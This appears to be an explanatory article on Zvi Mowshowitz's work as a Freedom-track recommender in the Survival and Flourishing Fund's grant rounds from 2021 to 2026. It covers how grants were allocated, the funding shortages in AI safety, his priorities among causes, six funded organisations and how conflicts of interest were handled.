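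Allowing negative values would greatly change an average like the synthetic mean. If three of twelve recommenders value a project at 10 and the other nine enter zero, the average is 2.5, whether the nine are indifferent or alarmed. If they are alarmed and can enter −10, the average is −5. But a single recommender could then enter −1,000 and block any project. Mowshowitz had tried to think of mathematical solutions, but they all gave recommenders strong incentives to be strategic. He doesn't mention negative values in his 2024 account.

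The 2021 group had also given up its power to keep a grant off the public list. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use that power against one organisation that received money, and against two others if they had come any closer to receiving some. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a milder option for recommenders in the following round, who could publicly disendorse a grant that stayed on the list.

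SFF marks each disendorsement with an asterisk. The only two in 2024 were for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. Mowshowitz had spoken to the institute in 2021, hoping its cities would allow things that rich countries don't, such as trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He admired the institute's honesty in telling him that this wasn't what it did, but it got no grant that round. SFF doesn't identify who in the Freedom track supported the institute in 2024 or which two recommenders objected, so Mowshowitz's position is unclear.

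Disendorsement doesn't prevent an organization from being recommended for a grant. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund put two asterisks next to the company Ovelle Bio, which still got a recommendation of $667,000, including $108,000 from the synthetic mean.

In 2021, Mowshowitz would have vetoed AIObjectives@Foresight, the only recipient he considered actively harmful. He accepted that some of its research, on getting AI to do what people actually want, was worthwhile. But he associated the organisation with people who worry mainly that AI will be biased, too capitalist or not democratic enough, and he thought the grant would give them influence to promote mistaken views. Some other recommenders were more concerned that its politics would damage the reputation of AI safety.

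This was the AI Objectives Institute, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists as receiving $485,000 in 2021 through the Foresight Institute. Peter Eckersley, the privacy expert behind it, died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over. IAPP's *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a short notice from an association of privacy professionals, describes the institute's goal as steering AI away from destructive forces such as the climate crisis, income inequality and nationalism. That goal still sounds close to the agenda Mowshowitz had objected to.

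The institute did better in 2024 than before, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommending $538,000 for it, $419,000 from the Fairness track and $119,000 from the synthetic mean. Nothing came from Mowshowitz's Freedom track or from the Main track, where Turan was a recommender. Getting nothing from the Freedom track fits Mowshowitz's earlier objection, but many other organisations also got nothing from it.

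The grant has no asterisk, so Mowshowitz didn't publicly disendorse it. He may have changed his view of the institute under its new leader, or decided an objection wasn't worth making. His 2024 account doesn't mention it. In 2026 the institute received another $312,000.

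## Choosing causes and organisations when money is short

In 2021 Mowshowitz thought the round had "Too Much Money". He attributed this mostly to cryptocurrency, which had made several donors in the area very rich. They wanted to support existing organisations that fitted familiar causes, and there weren't enough good ones. He looked for more applicants and found only Emergent Ventures India. The AI safety work described in that round's applications made him despair.

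One of the largest crypto fortunes disappeared in November 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed. By 2024 Mowshowitz had "an embarrassment of riches" among applicants, and several good ones asked for far more than any single recommender could give.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sat in the Main track and saw the same shortage. As Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, explains, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

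- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on what comes after AI safety, such as whether digital minds can have feelings
- the community around LessWrong, including Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- programmes for high school students

It also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, and it couldn't pay for political campaigns.

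Todd guessed that groups in these areas had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. So if a project elsewhere had to do 10 units of good per dollar to get funded, a project in one of these areas had to do 15 to 30. He doesn't show how he arrived at the figure, and it is probably best read as an experienced person's impression.

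Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, gave a different account of the right-leaning groups. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he reported that other donors had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up only a few that looked good enough. Todd and Muehlhauser may just have had different standards. SFF recommended $518,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, Todd's example of a group that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

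### Where another $10 million would have gone

SFF also tried to show other donors what the round had left unfunded. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) reports the results when staff reran the allocation with an extra $5 million and with an extra $10 million, divided among the recommenders according to Tallinn's curves.

MATS would have received another $220,000 in the smaller scenario and $440,000 in the larger one. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy, would have received $320,000 or $640,000. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $120,000, the AI Futures Project $80,000 and the Topos Institute $70,000, but only in the $10 million scenario. Lightcone and MIRI's general work appear in neither scenario, even though Good Ventures had stopped funding both.

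Someone may still have wanted to give them more. SFF listed an amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had asked for, so a modest addition to a very large request would be missing. The listed amounts add up to only about $2.9 million of the extra $5 million, and $8.1 million of the extra $10 million.

Todd warned that the list "isn't super reliable", because recommenders had thought less about grants beyond the actual budget. He would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risks, get $1 million. It got about $250,000, and the larger scenario adds only about $100,000. One reader replied that Todd's post had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares and donate the money.

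### What he put first

With so many good applicants, Mowshowitz had to decide which kinds of work mattered most. In 2021 he had been comfortable leaving money for a later round. By 2024 he thought AI might soon match human abilities and then far exceed them. Even if it didn't, he expected governments and companies to soon make choices about AI that would be hard to reverse. He concluded that donors should spend much more aggressively.

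Suppose a donor can turn $1.00 into $1.20 by waiting three years, but there is a 30% chance that by then it will be too late to help. Waiting then yields 84 cents on average, so later projects would have to do about 1.2 times as much good per dollar to break even. Todd thought that AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, might later be able to use very large sums, and that future opportunities could be even better. But he also expected new donors to fill the most urgent gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give now.

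Mowshowitz's biggest decision about causes was to give low priority to talent funnels and other "meta" work that supports a field without doing its main job. Good organisations were already short of money, and he didn't see why they needed more potential staff. He made an exception for leaders and managers, who seemed scarce everywhere. He also expected other recommenders to fund talent funnels, and they did. All of the money for MATS came from the Main track, as did $507,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, which supports journalists covering AI.

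Mowshowitz accepted that people could reasonably disagree, because developing talent often produces good results. He was more enthusiastic about programmes that get people into government, where they don't compete for the same donations. Todd thought MATS had a strong enough record to justify paying for more places, even if each extra place did somewhat less good.

Mowshowitz gave nothing to regranters because they would have used SFF's money to look for good projects, and he already had more of those than he could fund. In 2021 he had also disliked seeing effective altruism's funds give money to one another. But he thought regranters were a reasonable choice for donors with little time, and better than SFF at making small grants to individuals. If he had to choose one regranter to receive a large sum, he would choose SFF itself. The Main track recommended $530,000 for another regranter,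 the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and other recommenders thought its leader, Thomas Larsen, had very good judgment.

Mowshowitz kept some money for agent foundations, which is mathematical research on how intelligent agents reason and make decisions. Its supporters hope to build AI that people can understand from the start, instead of training a huge network and trying to work out what it does. He thought the research probably wouldn't make enough progress to matter, but few people were working on it and success could be extremely valuable. He gave it less weight than in 2021 because there might be less time for it to produce results.

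The case against even this much support is fairly strong. Mowshowitz himself worried that researchers might write papers that nobody reads or uses. According to Todd, Good Ventures had decided that most agent foundations work fell below its funding bar. MIRI, where much of this research began, had closed its agent foundations team because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time.

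Mowshowitz also favoured organisations that other donors find hard to assess. He saw less value in large grants to well-known groups that could raise money elsewhere, though he still liked to give them a little as an endorsement. He advised other donors to do much the same. If an obviously excellent project still needs money, other donors have probably looked at it and said no. A good project that few donors know about may lack money simply because the others haven't heard of it.

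This was hard to do in a round where he relied on quick, strong signals. A project that confuses other donors will often confuse a rushed recommender too, unless the recommender knows the people involved. Relying on other donors to pay for the obvious choices is also a problem. Mowshowitz argued a year later that charities have a reason to put their best work in danger if donors give only when that work is in danger. He told donors who always insist on being the "funder of last resort" to stop.

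He also wanted donors to reward past successes. Suppose one project has a 5% chance of doing $20 million worth of good, and another will certainly do $500,000 worth. The risky project is worth twice as much on average, but 95% of the time its team will have nothing to show when they next ask for money. If it succeeds, they may only get their budget renewed, just as the safe project's team does.

Paying people after a big success would make such risks more attractive. The 2021 recommenders had discussed a "hindsight grant" for ALLFED's part in founding its field, but by 2024 Mowshowitz still found little enthusiasm for doing this on a large scale. Money spent rewarding past work can't fund new work, and rewards encourage risk-taking only if people expect them in advance. One recommender with about $1 million can't do much to create that expectation.

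### What counts as freedom

His place in the Freedom track also made freedom a priority for him. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that a panel seeking consensus may neglect values that have become associated with the political left or right, even if everyone would benefit from them. SFF calls a society free when people can pursue their own goals "without fear of arbitrary interference" from those in power, and it worries that AI will make it much easier to control people. It didn't intend the track to support right-leaning politics in general.

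At the first meeting, Mowshowitz asked how much weight freedom should get. The answer was to give it some weight, but not so much that he ignored everything else. Few applicants had a strong case based on freedom. He moved those up substantially, but still considered every applicant and gave money to what seemed the best causes.

He found it hard to say what promotes freedom. People have to be alive to be free, so preventing a catastrophe counts, but other recommenders were already working on that. Letting everyone use a technology looks like freedom, but it may help people who want to take freedom away. Light regulation now might prevent much harsher regulation later. He also wondered whether the track should favour helping the United States beat China in AI, since he considered the Chinese Communist Party very bad for freedom. He chose Operation Warp Speed, the American government programme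 that sped up the development of Covid vaccines, as the most pro-freedom thing of the previous five years.

SFF's definition doesn't settle these questions, because most are about what will happen later if people do or don't act now. The track's two largest recommendations were for groups that aren't mainly about freedom: $353,000 for Global Shield, which urges governments to prepare for global catastrophes, and $352,000 for the AI Futures Project.

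Mowshowitz was more troubled by the track's isolation from the other nine recommenders, which made it hard to divide up the work. It also made his strategy riskier, because he was leaving some organisations to other recommenders without being able to ask whether they planned to fund them.

### Six organisations

Mowshowitz gives each charity on his list for other donors a confidence level. High confidence means he knew enough to be sure the charity was at least a good choice. Even low confidence is praise, since most applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) didn't make the list. The table sets his ratings for six organisations beside the amounts SFF published. Three people produced the Freedom figures, so they don't show his own choices.

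| Organisation | His confidence in 2024 | Freedom track | Total recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | High | $2,000 | $204,000 |
| MIRI | High | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| AI Futures Project | High | $352,000 | $505,000 |
| Topos Institute | High | $213,000 | $213,000 |
| MATS Research | Medium | $0 | $639,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | High | $28,000 | $513,500 |

METR is his main example of an excellent organisation that didn't need his support. Donors well outside the usual circle knew how good its work was, and its budget was quickly outgrowing SFF's. He preferred to save his money for groups with fewer alternatives. METR soon received major funding from elsewhere, and he listed its funding needs as "None Whatsoever". A year later it was raising money again, and he recommended it to donors who wanted to make a large gift they could easily justify.

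He used similar reasoning for MIRI, whose best-known figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI had turned mainly to campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Mowshowitz thought it deserved support even where he disagreed with it, but it needed more than his whole budget, and he thought others could easily understand its cause. But in this round nobody outside the Freedom track recommended anything for it, and Good Ventures had already left. Donors may have understood MIRI's cause and still not wanted to fund it. In 2025 he still had high confidence in MIRI and considered its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least a modest success.

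The AI Futures Project was the applicant Mowshowitz most wanted to fund and his best case for rewarding past actions. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he apparently gave up most of his net worth to keep the right to criticise the company. Mowshowitz believed this enabled other OpenAI staff to speak up too. Of the six, the group is the clearest success, and its success came quickly. It went on to publish *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, which, according to Mowshowitz, the US vice president read and took seriously. By late 2025 the group had enough money for the medium term.

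He was just as confident in the Topos Institute, but for a different reason. He was sure that its mathematicians would do serious work that might help with AI alignment, so he considered it a good bet even though he thought the work would probably come to nothing. By 2025 Topos was working with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

MATS got the largest total of the six but nothing from the Freedom track. Mowshowitz had heard only good things about it, and told donors to support it if they wanted to train new alignment researchers. In 2025 he called its recruits outstanding but kept his confidence at medium.

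Lightcone was in a difficult position in 2024 because a lawsuit by FTX had made it very hard to raise money until the two sides settled, and the settlement was expensive. Mowshowitz thought that losing LessWrong or Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue in Berkeley, would be a serious mistake. He declared conflicts of interest, as he was on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Lightcone's former parent organisation, his writing appears on LessWrong, and he had known the staff for a long time. In 2025 he repeated the disclosure and made Lightcone his top choice in any category. He thought it could use more than ten times its annual cost of about $3 million and still get excellent results.

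### Balsa and conflicts of interest

Mowshowitz's own charity, Balsa Research, was also in the round. It commissions studies of the Jones Act, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built, owned and crewed by Americans. He wants Congress to repeal the act. He believes people won't fight to protect the future unless they have some hope for it, and that practical improvements can give them hope. He put Balsa first on his list, joking that he made the rules, and took no pay from the charity.

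SFF recommended $33,000 for Balsa, all of it from the Freedom track. Neither Mowshowitz nor SFF's announcement describes how the 2024 round handled conflicts of interest. If SFF kept its 2021 rule, the money for Balsa came from one or both of the two people in the track other than Mowshowitz. So did the track's $28,000 for Lightcone, if the group treated his conflict there as it had in 2021.

In a similar case, the same track recommended $38,000 for Psychosecurity Ethics, a project on AI and psychological manipulation. Mowshowitz lists its leader as "Neil Watson", apparently a misspelling of Nell Watson, one of the other two Freedom recommenders. He writes that he was excited to help fund it, which is consistent with Watson stepping aside, and both grants were small. But on a panel of three, a rule against funding oneself still leaves an awkward decision to two colleagues who have just spent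 hours in meetings with the project's leader.

### What changed after 2024

After his third round, Mowshowitz was less sceptical of talent funnels, though he still ranked them low when giving out SFF's money. He expected employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to be able to sell shares soon and donate the proceeds, so there might be plenty of money to employ trainees by the time they were ready. He also saw more value in getting people who care about safety into government and AI companies, but worried that some would end up making AI more powerful instead.

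Most of his other changes were about particular organisations. He raised his confidence in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague after it published *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how people could slowly lose control to AI. He lowered it for SaferAI, which works on safety standards, because its leader was leaving to start a company. He also became less sure of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, partly because he feared it was asking the government for too little. The Main track had recommended over $1 million for it in 2024.

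The shortage continued in 2025, even though SFF recommended far more money than in 2024. There were more good applicants, and many were growing faster than SFF could support them. The main round of 2026 was over three times as large as the 2024 round. Moskovitz, whose foundation had dropped several of these areas, was now giving through SFF himself, and Good Ventures was again willing to consider some right-leaning AI policy groups.

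Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *Giving Tuesday* on 1 December 2026 that he hadn't had time to update the charity list that year, and wrote a shorter piece focused on Lightcone Commons instead. Balsa had hired a full-time shipping policy analyst in Washington in May and hoped to raise $650,000 for the following year.

Much larger sums may be coming. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. In *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, the economist Arnold Kling (2026) quotes a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together intend to give about $37 billion a year more than donors give now. Kling would rather see such money invested in businesses.

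Most of that will probably go to other causes, and it may take years to arrive. But 1% of it would be $370 million a year, nearly six times what SFF's main round recommended in 2026. Donors could then have more money than good organisations to give it to, as they did in 2021, and Mowshowitz's main argument against talent funnels would no longer apply.
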